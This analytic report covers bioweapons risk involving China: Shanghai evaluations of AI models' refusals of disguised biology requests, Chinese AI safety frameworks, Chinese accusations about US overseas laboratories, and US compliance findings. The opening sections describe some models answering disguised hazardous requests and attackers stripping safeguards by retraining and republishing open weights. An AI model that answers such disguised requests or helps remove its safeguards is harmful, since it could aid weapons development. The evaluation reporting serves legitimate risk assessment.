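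Greater ability had no consistent effect on the models' safety. When the laboratory switched on step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's refusal rate for the disguised requests rose from 68% to 96%, but Qwen-3-32b's fell from 32% to 19%. This suggests that refusals depend heavily on how a developer trains its model, which Chinese developers could change.

The laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and said it would need to study possible attacks more closely to reach a firmer conclusion. When Anthropic had similar doubts about Claude Opus 4, it turned on stronger safeguards. The Shanghai researchers were testing other companies' models, so they could only publish their results.

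The tests also do not show that the four attackers would gain as much as expected. The experts behind the list expected troubleshooting to help novices significantly, but the Cambridge trial found no clear benefit for novices in the laboratory. The Shanghai report shows what the models know and what they refuse to answer, which helps compare developers but reveals little about who could make a weapon.

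### What Chinese developers do

In February 2026 the laboratory updated its report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), with tests of 13 newer models, including ones from the Chinese companies Moonshot, MiniMax, ByteDance and Tencent. The tests covered cyberattacks, manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The update includes no new biological results, so readers can't use it to compare these models with DeepSeek-R1 on biology.

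Other Chinese work has also focused more on cyberattacks. A major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against such misuse, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating the most serious AI risks lagged behind the American one.

The clearest example of caution by a Chinese developer is Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Citing dual-use risks, the company first let vetted security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues, who work at Concordia AI and Z.AI, present this release as an example for others to follow. But they give no biological results for GLM-5.3, and the choice of security partners suggests that Z.AI may have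 been mainly concerned about cyberattacks.

Tse and colleagues sort attackers by their ability to alter a model, which has little to do with their knowledge of biology. Ordinary users use ready-made tricks to get past safeguards. Skilled developers can retrain a model on a single machine, and professional teams can rebuild it more thoroughly. Well-resourced actors have money, data and computing power comparable to those of the company that made the model. A government could belong in the last group, though Tse and colleagues do not name one.

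Under this scheme, a microbiologist in a state program would be an ordinary user unless the government also supplied AI engineers. Tse and colleagues think the largest open-weight models are dangerous mainly in the hands of well-resourced actors, because these models are expensive to run and retrain. But one such actor could remove the safeguards and publish the result for anyone to download, including novices.

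They therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it. They also want a lower threshold for open-weight models than for closed ones, so a level of ability that Anthropic could tolerate behind its classifiers might be too dangerous to release openly. The standard is demanding, and outsiders could tell whether a developer had met it only if the developer published the results of deliberately retraining its own model for misuse.

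Industry commitments are harder to assess. By early 2025, 17 Chinese companies had endorsed a set of AI Safety Commitments, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*. Signing shows that a company accepts safety as a public responsibility, but without subsequent test results it is little evidence about biological risk. Reflection, a competitor of the model's developer, ran one of the few public trials of a leading Chinese model with novices, a small and inconclusive test of Kimi K3.

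### How much weight these texts carry

Chinese diplomats have warned about non-state actors as well as states. At the United Nations in September 2025, the senior diplomat Ma Zhaoxu urged major powers to cooperate to prevent terrorist and criminal groups from misusing AI, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In the same remarks, he treated governments as the danger in lethal autonomous weapons, asking those powers to avoid an arms race.

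Chinese specialists say much the same at home. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a report by Lu, Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026), is entirely about the misuse of AI by non-state actors.

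The absence of state programs from AI safety texts is weak evidence that Chinese experts consider them unimportant. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, drew on experts from Chinese companies and institutes to assess the risks of AI. They put misuse and crime among the most pressing. But they decided at the outset not to examine military uses of AI, though they acknowledged these were important. With that scope, the report would be unlikely to cover a state program however much its contributors feared one.

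TC260's framework also has less political authority than a State Council white paper, which did not connect AI with pathogens. The framework's influence comes from the Cyberspace Administration, which can turn technical advice into standards that companies must follow. Sheehan and Singer point out that biological weapons are one of nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, and that control of politically sensitive content has driven most of China's binding AI rules so far.

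It is unclear how closely the leadership follows the specialists' concerns. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought a speech by Xi Jinping showed signs of influence from the China AI Safety and Development Association, a group of experts founded that year who appear genuinely worried about catastrophic risks, but Geopolitechs thought many academic debates about AI had limited influence on policy. Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. His speaking there shows that AI matters to the leadership, but not that biological misuse is a high priority. A Chinese company has a much stronger legal reason to stop its chatbot from discussing forbidden political topics than to follow TC260's advice about terrorists.

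## What does China allege about American laboratories abroad?

Chinese officials have accused the US government of dropping germs in the Korean War, of possibly starting the COVID-19 pandemic, and of controlling military laboratories in Ukraine and dozens of other countries. Unlike the Chinese AI safety texts, these accusations are about a state and hardly mention terrorists. In each case, the evidence that the United States made or used biological weapons is poor. But the US military does fund laboratories abroad and runs a few itself, so China's complaint about secrecy is stronger than its complaint about weapons.

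### Germ warfare in Korea

In February 1952 the North Korean and Chinese governments accused American forces of dropping infected insects from aircraft. The US government denied the accusation and asked the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate. China and North Korea would not accept the Red Cross as neutral, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for an inquiry.

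The World Peace Council, a Soviet-backed organisation, set up its own commission of six scientists, from Britain, Sweden, France, Italy, Brazil and the Soviet Union. The best known was Joseph Needham, a British biochemist and historian of Chinese science. After a summer in China and North Korea, they concluded that American forces had used biological weapons against both countries, with methods that seemed to build on those of Japan's Unit 731. But they relied mostly on specimens, laboratory results and witnesses that their hosts supplied, and on confessions by captured American airmen. The airmen withdrew the confessions after their release and said their captors had coerced them. People who believe the allegation reply that the airmen faced prosecution at home unless they withdrew the confessions.

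In January 1998 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents from 1952 and 1953. Leitenberg and the historian Kathryn Weathersby published English translations and commentaries later that year. In a message from May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that it had been misled by false information and that the accusations against the Americans "were fictitious". Other documents describe how North Korean officials, with help from Soviet advisers, prepared false sites of infection before foreign investigators arrived.

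These documents would settle the matter if historians could see the originals. Historians have only copies that someone made by hand in a closed Russian archive, and nobody has published photographs of the originals. The documents also date from the struggle to succeed Stalin, when the security chief Lavrenty Beria was looking for ways to discredit rivals. The Canadian historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman argued in a 1998 book that the United States had waged a secret biological campaign. They documented American research, planning and contacts with Japanese experts, but found no order for an attack and no American record of one.

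Later evidence from the Chinese side supports the Soviet documents. Wu Zhili, who had run the health service of the Chinese forces in Korea, called the affair a false alarm in a memoir that a Chinese magazine published in 2013, after his death. Declassified American intercepts do show Chinese and North Korean units reporting germ attacks. These reports could mean that the attacks were real, but soldiers whose commanders had told them to look out for strange insects would have sent similar reports anyway. Most likely, a sincere fear came first and officials then fabricated evidence for it. The Chinese government has never withdrawn the accusation.

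### Fort Detrick and COVID-19

Fort Detrick, the army base where Bruce Ivins worked, is a natural target for suspicion because it also housed the old American offensive program. In the 1980s the Soviet Union falsely claimed that the AIDS virus came from there, according to Fortune (2022).

In March 2020 Zhao Lijian, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, wrote on Twitter that the US army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan, where American soldiers had competed in the Military World Games the previous October. He offered no evidence that any of them had carried the virus. Chinese officials later focused on Fort Detrick and in 2021 called for the World Health Organization (WHO) to inspect it.

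US regulators did suspend Fort Detrick's work on the most dangerous pathogens in the summer of 2019, partly because of problems with the base's wastewater treatment. The connection to COVID-19 is a guess based on timing, and nobody has shown that the virus was at the base. Fortune described the references to Fort Detrick as a diversion tactic that Chinese diplomats used when asked about the origin of COVID-19.

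China had already extended the accusation to laboratories abroad. According to China Daily (2020), Zhao asked in October 2020 why the US military was leading the effort to build them and whether they might leak. He cited an American newspaper's report of hundreds of accidental exposures to deadly pathogens in US laboratories since 2003. Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to clarify biological militarization activities* (2020) shows that Zhao was answering a question about Dmitry Medvedev, a senior Russian official who had complained about laboratories in former Soviet republics. So China and Russia were making the same complaint sixteen months before the invasion of Ukraine.

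Most of these statements are about the danger of an accidental leak, which would not be an attack and could come from a laboratory outside any weapons program. The accusation about laboratories in Ukraine, however, became one of preparing for war.

### The accusation about Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022 and soon announced that its troops had found evidence of American weapons research there. Three weeks before the invasion, China and Russia had expressed serious concern in a joint statement about "bioweapons activities" by the United States and its allies.

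On 8 March a reporter from the state-owned Shenzhen TV asked Zhao about the laboratories. He replied that Russia had found the United States using them for "bio-military plans", according to the official transcript from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on March 8, 2022* (2022). He said that the Pentagon had "absolute control" over 26 laboratories and related facilities in Ukraine, that all the country's dangerous pathogens had to be stored in them, and that nobody could release information without American approval. He called this "merely the tip of the iceberg", saying that the United States controlled 336 laboratories in 30 countries.

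*China repeats false claim that U.S has biolabs in Ukraine* (Curet, 2022) quotes the White House press secretary, Jen Psaki, who answered that the United States "does not develop or possess such weapons anywhere". VOA's *How China Spread Kremlin’s False Biolab Claims* quotes a 2020 interview with Joanna Wintrol, who had headed the Pentagon's threat reduction office in Kyiv. She said that the Ukrainian government managed all of the laboratories and that no American scientists worked there. The VOA article also quotes a similar statement from Ukraine's security service. VOA was a broadcaster funded by the US government, and the people it quotes on this point worked for the two accused governments, so their word alone would not convince a sceptic.

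Some of the other evidence is more independent. Several Russian biologists, among them Eugene Lewitin, read the lists of destroyed samples that Moscow had published and told The Intercept that the lists described ordinary public health collections. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, said the UN was "not aware" of any biological weapons program in Ukraine, according to Science Feedback. UN officials also said they had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate, which makes her statement weaker evidence.

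Neither of the two statements that commentators took as confessions was one. The first was the WHO's advice to Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens. Annie Lab (2022), a Hong Kong fact-checking project, found that the advice was meant to prevent spills, which are a danger in a war zone whatever a laboratory uses its samples for. The second came on 8 March, when the US diplomat Victoria Nuland told the Senate that Ukraine had biological research facilities. Global Times' *Chinese FM demands US provides details on biological military activities* presented this as a reversal after repeated American denials of owning or operating laboratories there, but Ukraine can have research facilities without the United States owning or operating them.

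Politics probably affected how far the story spread in China. VOA describes a leaked instruction of 22 February to staff at a Chinese state outlet not to post anything unfavourable to Russia. Hashtags about Zhao's accusation then drew hundreds of millions of views on Weibo, a Chinese social network.

### What the United States funds and runs

The laboratories at issue belong to a program that Congress created in 1991 to secure or dismantle Soviet weapons of mass destruction. It became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program, often called Nunn-Lugar after two senators. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency runs its biological branch, the Biological Threat Reduction Program.

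Soviet laboratories had left behind collections of dangerous pathogens and thousands of scientists whose pay had collapsed. The program improved locks and storage, and paid for peaceful research. The Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit quoted by VOA, said in 2005 that these scientists might otherwise attract "states or independent groups" looking for biological weapons. The program's designers therefore feared that the remains of the Soviet weapons program would supply a terrorist group or another government, and they paid for better laboratories to prevent it. Chinese officials now cite those laboratories as evidence of an American state weapons program.

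Over time the work shifted towards detecting disease. By August 2023 the program was investing in human and animal health systems to help partner countries find and report outbreaks sooner, according to a fact sheet from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (2023). The program has more than 30 foreign partners, including Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, which are on good terms with Russia.

Since an agreement in August 2005, the Pentagon has paid for security upgrades at Ukrainian laboratories that hold pathogen collections. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's fact sheet on Ukraine lists 46 "laboratories, facilities and diagnostic sites" under the health and agriculture ministries. The Americans therefore acknowledge more sites than the 26 that Zhao, the Chinese spokesman, accused them of having. The agency also lists three mobile laboratories that it gave to Ukraine's defence ministry to improve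 disease surveillance in the armed forces. This gift means that the program was not purely civilian, although mobile diagnostic laboratories are not weapons.

The US military also runs its own medical laboratories abroad, separately from the threat reduction program. The army has worked with the Thai military at a research institute in Bangkok for more than sixty years and has another unit in Kenya. The navy has research units in Peru and Southeast Asia, and had one in Cairo for decades before moving it to Italy. These laboratories study diseases such as malaria and dengue, which threaten soldiers as well as local people. The official denials concerned Ukraine and the laboratories in the threat reduction program. A broader claim that the United States has no military biological laboratories abroad would be false.

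### Where the figure of 336 came from

The alleged number of laboratories grew quickly. In October 2021 the Chinese and Russian foreign ministers put it at more than 200, and five months later Zhao said it was 336. The wording of the accusation also changed.

| Date | Speaker | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2021 | Chinese and Russian foreign ministers | Over 200 US laboratories "deployed outside its national territory" |
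| November 2021 | United States, in a paper for BWC members | Support for laboratories through the Biological Threat Reduction Program |
| 8 March 2022 | Zhao Lijian, Foreign Ministry | 336 laboratories in 30 countries "under its control" |
| 16 March 2022 | Zhao Lijian | The United States "has 336 bio-labs in 30 countries", according to its own submission |
| 24 March 2022 | Wu Qian, Defence Ministry | The United States has 336 "biolabs" and does more military biological work than any other country |

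Zhao gave no source for the number on 8 March. On 16 March, he attributed it to "what has been submitted by the US" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian’s Regular Press Conference on March 16, 2022*, 2022). Huanqiu, the website of the Chinese-language Global Times, traced it to data that the United States had given to a meeting of BWC members.

This almost certainly means the meeting held in Geneva from 22 to 25 November 2021, which the pandemic had delayed by a year. *The 2020 Meeting of States Parties* (2021), a daily record of the meeting by the BioWeapons Prevention Project (BWPP), a network of nongovernmental groups, mentions a US working paper on laboratory support through the Biological Threat Reduction Program. The forum and subject both fit, and the program's partners, about 30 in number, fit the figure of 30 countries. This is still an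 inference, but no other published source fits as well.

If it is right, the 336 were laboratories that had received American support. The United States had submitted the paper as a report on its activities under Article X, the part of the BWC about peaceful cooperation in biology. Support can mean a new building, repairs, equipment or supplies. Ukraine's security service described repairs and new equipment at state laboratories in several regions. A ministry that accepts equipment from the Pentagon keeps control of its laboratory.

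The number may therefore be accurate while the claim based on it is false. Chinese officials replaced "supported" with "under its control" and then with "has", and by 24 March Wu was citing the total alongside a claim about military activity, as CGTN's *U.S. owes the world an explanation on biolabs* (2022) reported. American funding of the 336 laboratories is documented, but nobody has shown that any of them makes weapons. Both governments' accounts of the laboratories in Ukraine contradict the claim of American control, and for the other 29 countries Chinese officials have asserted control without showing how it works.

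The United States had also answered the accusation before the alleged number of laboratories reached 336. When China read out the October joint statement at the November meeting, the US delegation replied that the laboratories belonged to the countries they were in. Zhao did not address that reply in March, although diplomats from his ministry had heard it.

The United States reported its assistance to other treaty members, apparently with a precise count, and that count became the best-known detail of the accusation. Being open about biological work can therefore give a government's critics more to quote than reporting nothing would.

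### Russia's complaint to the Security Council

Russia took the accusation further than China by using two BWC procedures that members had hardly ever used. Article V allows a member to ask for a consultative meeting to clear up a suspicion, and Article VI allows it to complain to the UN Security Council that another member has broken the treaty.

The consultative meeting took place in Geneva on 26 August and from 5 to 9 September 2022. Russia submitted written questions to the United States and Ukraine about the laboratories. American and Ukrainian experts gave technical presentations to delegations from 89 countries, according to HSToday's *U.S. Refutes Russia’s Claims of Biological Weapons Development in Ukraine* (2022), which carried the American account. The meeting ended without consensus, as was likely because every member has to agree, including Russia and the United States.

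In October Russia complained to the Security Council under Article VI, which UNODA says no country had invoked before. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of the Council's members to investigate. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if none of its three opponents had held a veto.

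The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* describes the vote as a rejection of Russia's claims, though the Council only declined to open an investigation and made no finding about the laboratories. The ten abstentions could reflect disbelief or a wish to stay out of a dispute between great powers. But Russia had spent eight months presenting its evidence without persuading any of the ten to support an investigation.

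The evidence did not improve afterwards. At the BWC's review conference later that year, the Russian delegation showed a short film. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it included crop-spraying drones in a car park, which Russia said had been modified to carry weapons, and cardboard boxes with stickers from the US aid agency. It also showed a list of pathogen samples supposedly kept in a laboratory and destroyed before filming. This evidence does not distinguish a weapons laboratory from a farm and a clinic that receive foreign aid.

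China's vote fits what Zhao said on 16 March, when he was more careful than he had been the week before. He welcomed a joint international assessment of Russia's documents and promised that China would listen to American explanations "in a fair and just manner". Voting to investigate did not commit China to believing the charge, and it let China support Russia at little risk, since the resolution had no chance of passing. China did not file a complaint of its own, although the accusation was supposed to cover 30 countries, some of them close to China's borders.

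### The case about secrecy

The strongest Chinese argument does not depend on the laboratories making weapons. The US military pays for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens near China's and Russia's borders, while the US government opposes a system of international inspection. Neighbouring countries cannot tell from outside what work the laboratories do, and under the BWC the legality of that work depends entirely on its purpose. The United States would probably make the same argument if China's army funded laboratories in Mexico.

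The documents give the allegation some support. Under the 2005 agreement with Ukraine, Ukraine is to share copies of dangerous strains with the Pentagon, and its health ministry is asked to withhold from the public any information the Pentagon marks as sensitive. Zhao's claim that nothing could come out without American approval looks like an exaggeration of this clause. The laboratories also benefit the United States. The National Academies' *A Strategic Vision for Biological Threat Reduction* (2020) concludes that the Pentagon's health work abroad has helped Americans by advancing knowledge of how diseases spread and contributing to medical countermeasures. The same knowledge could inform offensive work, as with any dual-use research, including that of Chinese military laboratories.

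Zhao also had a point about American credibility. He complained that the United States demands verification from others but expects people to accept its own word, and he recalled the vial that Colin Powell held up at the Security Council in 2003 to argue that Iraq had biological weapons. Iraq turned out to have none. A government that went to war partly because of that mistake can't expect its claim of "full compliance" to end a discussion. But the example also counts against Zhao, because Russia and China were now inferring weapons from ambiguous evidence about laboratories, as Powell had.

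The American reply is strongest on ownership. Lentzos reports in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that, at the November 2021 meeting, the deputy head of the US delegation said the sites were public and animal health facilities that their own governments owned and operated, and called the accusations "pure disinformation, plain and simple". The program is also hardly secret. The United States describes it in a public database of assistance to BWC members, hosted by the UN's office in Geneva, and the US embassy in Kyiv had a web page about it. The US delegate added that it was ironic to hear a lecture on transparency from Russia and China, which may be fair but has no bearing on how open the American program is.

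The United States ended negotiations on a verification protocol in 2001 and still opposed a return to that approach twenty years later, though in November 2021 it proposed a group of experts to look for other ways to increase confidence in compliance. Zhao's claim that Washington alone has stood in the way of verification omits some of the history. China wanted some form of verification, but according to NTI's *China Biological Overview*, it joined Iran, Cuba and Pakistan in objecting to the 2001 draft because the four countries thought it favoured a discriminatory system of export controls.

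The two governments also mean different things by transparency. American officials mostly explain who owns the laboratories, while China asks what the Pentagon learns from the work done in them. Lists of projects, published results and visits by outsiders would do more to answer China's question than proof of ownership, as might Russia's proposal that countries declare their military laboratories abroad. The Americans have an equally reasonable complaint, since Chinese officials have kept repeating the charge of American control without engaging with the evidence against it.

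### Statements since 2025

Recent Chinese government publications are less direct about the laboratories than Zhao was. In April 2025 the State Council Information Office argued in a white paper on COVID-19 that the virus might have been spreading in the United States before the outbreak in Wuhan. The paper came out twelve days after the White House launched a website blaming a Chinese laboratory for the pandemic, so it was at least partly a reply. Neither the biosecurity section of the November 2025 arms control white paper nor the Chinese Foreign Ministry's April 2026 treaty summary repeats the accusation about laboratories.

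Beijing has not necessarily dropped the subject. The 2022 statements came from spokesmen answering questions during a crisis, often from Chinese state media. The Foreign Ministry can still make the accusation at press conferences without putting it in every document.

New American disclosures could revive the allegation. An item on the investment site Webull describes a declassified report by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence that supposedly lists more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including more than 40 in Ukraine, and accuses the government of concealing them. An investment site is a poor source for the contents of an intelligence report, so the claim should be treated as unconfirmed unless the original supports it. The Ukrainian figure would be unsurprising, because the Pentagon's fact sheet lists 46 sites there. A finding of deliberate concealment would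 be new and would support the Chinese complaint about secrecy, but it would not show that any laboratory made weapons.

Artificial intelligence is absent from the main statements. Zhao did not mention it on 8 or 16 March 2022, but ChatGPT did not come out until that November. Its absence from the Foreign Ministry's 2026 summary is more informative, because by then TC260 had been warning about AI and biological weapons for well over a year. The diplomats who accuse the United States and the specialists who worry about chatbots seem to discuss these issues separately. Chinese officials suspected an American state program long before AI could have helped one, so their accusations reveal little about which attackers they think AI would help.

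## What do US compliance reports say about China?

The US State Department believes that China had a biological weapons program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. It cannot tell whether China ever got rid of that program, and it is concerned about more recent Chinese military research on toxins, but it accuses only Russia and North Korea, not China, of running offensive programs today. In 2025 the department added a sentence to its compliance report about what China could probably do with AI, and at least one newspaper reported this as something China was already doing.

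### Who writes the report

US law requires the compliance report every year. *Assessing the 2020 Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Compliance Report* (Loftis, 2020) gives the deadline as 15 April. The State Department's arms control bureau leads the work, and the intelligence agencies supply most of the factual evidence. According to the State Department, the Director of National Intelligence must agree to the text, and the department consults the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the country's most senior military officer. Some findings appear only in secret annexes.

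The department uses two grades for other countries' treaty compliance. A "violation" means the United States has determined that a country broke its obligations. A "compliance concern" means it has reason to believe a country may have done so, but the facts or the law are too uncertain to decide.

The United States also assesses its own compliance, and found that it had kept all its commitments in 2024. In the April 2019 edition, the State Department said it had carefully reviewed U.S. conduct whenever another country formally raised a concern. By 2025, it promised such a review only for "legitimate" concerns, without explaining who decides which concerns are legitimate.

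Only states can join the treaties, so the report is almost entirely about governments, and we can infer little about what American officials fear from its silence about cults and lone actors. When officials wrote more generally about biological weapons in that April 2019 edition, they named both state and non-state actors. They warned that terrorists' past failures did not rule out future success, and listed amateur "biohacking" and the combination of AI with biology among their worries. They also thought present-day state programs were probably much smaller than the old ones, which would make them harder to spot.

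### China and North Korea in the 2025 edition

In the 2025 edition, the U.S. State Department assesses that North Korea "has an offensive BW program" (biological weapons or biological warfare) and is violating the BWC. It reaches the same conclusion about Russia. On China, it says only that past activities raise "concerns regarding its compliance" and that it lacks the information to decide whether China eliminated its old program.

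The department also places Iran in the lower category, but believes that Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes. In its entry on China, the department makes no judgement about present intentions and does not allege that China's leaders have approved a current program. Its own definition of a state program requires such approval.

The department's published evidence does not explain very well why its conclusion about North Korea is firmer than its conclusion about China. The North Korea entry mostly describes things the country could do, such as growing bacteria or editing genes, which China can certainly do too. The firmer conclusion is presumably based on intelligence that the department has not released.

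### An old program and new toxin research

The department believes that China made biological weapons at two facilities, one in Beijing and one in Lingbao, a city in central China. China "reportedly" turned six agents into weapons, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. The department does not name the source of those reports.

The department also misdates China's entry into the BWC. It says that production took place before China signed the treaty in 1972, but China joined only in 1984, the date given a few lines earlier in the same entry. The BWC did not bind China until then, but if the program ran until at least the late 1980s, it continued for several years after China joined and would have broken the treaty. The department does not call this a violation. Its finding about the old program concerns only China's duty to destroy what was left or turn it to peaceful use.

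China has submitted its yearly confidence-building declarations since 1989, a better record than many countries have. Just over 110 of the treaty's 186 members submitted one in 2024, and North Korea has sent only one since it joined, a blank form in 1990. But China has never declared an offensive program or identified the two facilities. Its declarations have therefore been incomplete for more than thirty years if the American account is right; otherwise, the United States is asking China to prove that it dismantled a program it never had.

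The recent work that raises concern is mainly on marine toxins, which are poisons from sea creatures. The department says that Chinese military research organisations have been studying them and that China's declarations omit this work. The declarations are a political commitment, so an omission does not by itself break the treaty, though it makes the work look more suspicious.

Studying toxins is lawful if the purpose is peaceful or protective. An army may want to treat soldiers who have been poisoned, and some marine toxins have medical uses. A synthetic copy of a cone snail toxin is an approved painkiller. The department has not published anything that shows the Chinese researchers' purpose.

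Toxins do not spread between people, so a toxin weapon could not start a pandemic. It would be better suited to an assassination or an attack on a limited area. The American concern about China is therefore quite different from the concern in Anthropic's higher threshold, which is about new weapons as destructive as COVID-19. In November 2024 the United States raised China's interest in toxins at a meeting of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, since toxins can fall under both the chemical and biological weapons treaties.

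### The sentence about AI

The entries on China in the 2023 and 2024 editions of the U.S. State Department's compliance report did not mention AI. In 2025 the department wrote that China "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI and machine learning tools "to advance efforts related to BW applications". No other country's entry in the biological part of the report has a similar sentence.

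The sentence is about ability. The department does not say that anyone in China has used AI for this purpose, or that China has a current weapons program that AI could help. Even the claim about ability is very modest, since it would be true of dozens of countries. China has many skilled biologists and some of the world's leading AI companies, and anyone can use publicly available tools.

The Washington Times (2025) nevertheless reported that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort", citing the compliance report. The department may have encouraged this misreading by listing the sentence under conduct that gives rise to concerns, even though it describes an ability to use AI rather than conduct.

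Just before the sentence about AI, the department says that China probably cannot make complex scientific equipment without Western innovation. Together the two sentences may be a comment on export controls, since Washington can try to withhold laboratory equipment from China but cannot withhold software that anyone can download.

The sentence still matters to the question of who the attacker is, because in this official American text the possible user of AI is a government and the tools are ones that no AI company controls. The classifiers and account checks in Western frontier frameworks would not affect a military institute running a public model on its own computers. The entry covers 2024, and public models have improved enormously since then, so there is now little doubt about China's ability, but it is as unclear as before whether anyone there is using AI to work on weapons.

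### How the wording changed

The American accusation used to be stronger. In 2005, according to NTI, the State Department said that China was violating the BWC. The table shows how the department has described China's activities since then. The 2019 wording comes from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Language in the 2019 report* (2019), and the 2021 wording comes from the Arms Control Association's *China, Pakistan Press BWC on New Guidelines*.

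| Edition | Wording on China's activities |
|---|---|
| 2005 | "maintains some elements of an offensive BW capability" in violation of the BWC |
| August 2019 | "biological activities with potential dual-use applications" |
| 2021 | "activities that raise concerns with regard to its obligations" |
| 2023 | "continued to engage in biological activities with potential BW applications" |
| 2024 | The same, "including possible development of toxins for military purposes" |
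| 2025 | "previously engaged in activities with potential BW applications", among them toxin "research" that the military might use |

Between 2005 and 2019, the State Department went from finding that China had committed a violation to expressing concern. It may have learned that China had stopped, or decided that its own earlier evidence was not good enough. China did not appear in every edition in between. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the biological part covered seven countries in 2015 but only Russia in 2018, so a country's absence does not show that it had been cleared.

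From 2019 to 2023 the language got harsher again, as "dual-use applications" became "BW applications", which leaves out any peaceful purpose. The department could have used either phrase for the same experiments, so the change does not show that the research had become more threatening.

The U.S. State Department (2023) complained that China's declarations left out military research on "marine and animal toxins". This was before April 2024, when, according to The Washington Times (2024), the government first aired its concern about marine toxins. The U.S. State Department (2024) added "possible development of toxins for military purposes" to its main finding.

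The 2025 entry replaced "possible development" with "research", which is legally milder because the BWC bans the development of weapons but does not mention research. It also changed "continued to engage" to "previously engaged", which makes it sound as if the work had stopped. But the same entry says that Chinese military medical institutions did toxin and biotechnology research with potential weapons applications in 2024, the year under review.

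The new wording most likely reflects a change in drafting. The 2025 edition was the first of President Trump's second term, and its introduction stresses that it covers events under the previous administration. "Previously" may refer to little more than that period. The department has not explained the wording, which is not evidence that China had ended the research.

No 2026 edition seems to be publicly available as of early December 2026, although it was due in April. In February, TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* described the April 2025 report as the most recent one. The department was also late in 2020, when it published a summary in April and the full report in June. Its latest public findings on China still cover only the period through 2024.

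### How concerns become accusations

People who repeat the findings often ignore the distinction between a concern and a violation. In 2020, some news reports said the United States had concluded that China was carrying out secret nuclear tests. Loftis pointed out that the department had only expressed concern about activities at the test site. That June, The Washington Times (2020) wrote that China was "conducting clandestine biological weapons-related research".

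Specialists can make the same mistake. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* said the 2022 edition had found that Russia, China and North Korea all failed to comply with the BWC. The 2021 and 2023 editions expressed only concerns about China's compliance, so this summary probably combined two grades that the department keeps apart. A bill in the U.S. Congress cites the 2021 findings on Russia and China in consecutive paragraphs, which makes the difference easy to overlook.

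Thomas DiNanno and Paula DeSutter, both former senior arms control officials at the State Department, accused the Biden administration of playing down Chinese violations, according to The Washington Times (2022). They objected that the 2021 edition left out information about secret virus research. This suggests that political choices affect what goes into the public version, but the department may also have left the material out because it was weak or classified.

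### Other American warnings

In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, which He Fuchu once led, and eleven of its research institutes. American companies now need a licence to sell them goods covered by US export rules. The department said the institutes used biotechnology to support the Chinese military, including work on "purported brain-control weaponry", but did not accuse them of making biological weapons.

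Imposing export restrictions requires much less proof than finding a treaty violation. The Commerce Department only has to decide that a buyer threatens American security or foreign policy interests, and military medicine can meet that test without being illegal. The restrictions therefore show that the US government regards the academy as part of China's military power, but they add little to the evidence of a weapons program.

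US intelligence agencies have also written mostly about capability. Their 2024 threat assessment listed China with Russia, Iran and North Korea as countries that could probably produce and use pathogens and toxins, which is probably true of any country with a large pharmaceutical industry.

The agencies' conclusion about COVID-19 is more definite, and it favors China. In August 2021 they judged that the virus "was not developed as a biological weapon", as the Arms Control Association reported. They disagreed about whether it came from an infected animal or a laboratory accident, but an accident would not by itself be evidence of a weapons program. In 2023 the U.S. State Department said it saw no connection between the origins of the pandemic and China's compliance with the BWC.

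In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress created, warned that China was close to dominating biotechnology and urged the US government to spend at least $15 billion on the field over five years. The commission's concerns went beyond military uses to medicines, supply chains and economic power. Chinese military writers make much the same argument about the United States, so each side can cite the other's warnings as a reason to invest more.

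American officials therefore treat China as a biological threat in several senses. The compliance report concerns a possible treaty breach, while the other documents are mostly about the military and economic strength China could gain from biology. Treating them all as evidence of a secret weapons program would make the case for one look stronger than it is.

### China's replies

China denies that it has ever had such a program. NTI quotes the Chinese delegation at a 1991 BWC conference as saying that China had a policy of "not developing, producing or stockpiling" these weapons. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still says that the country has "always implemented all its obligations" under the treaty.

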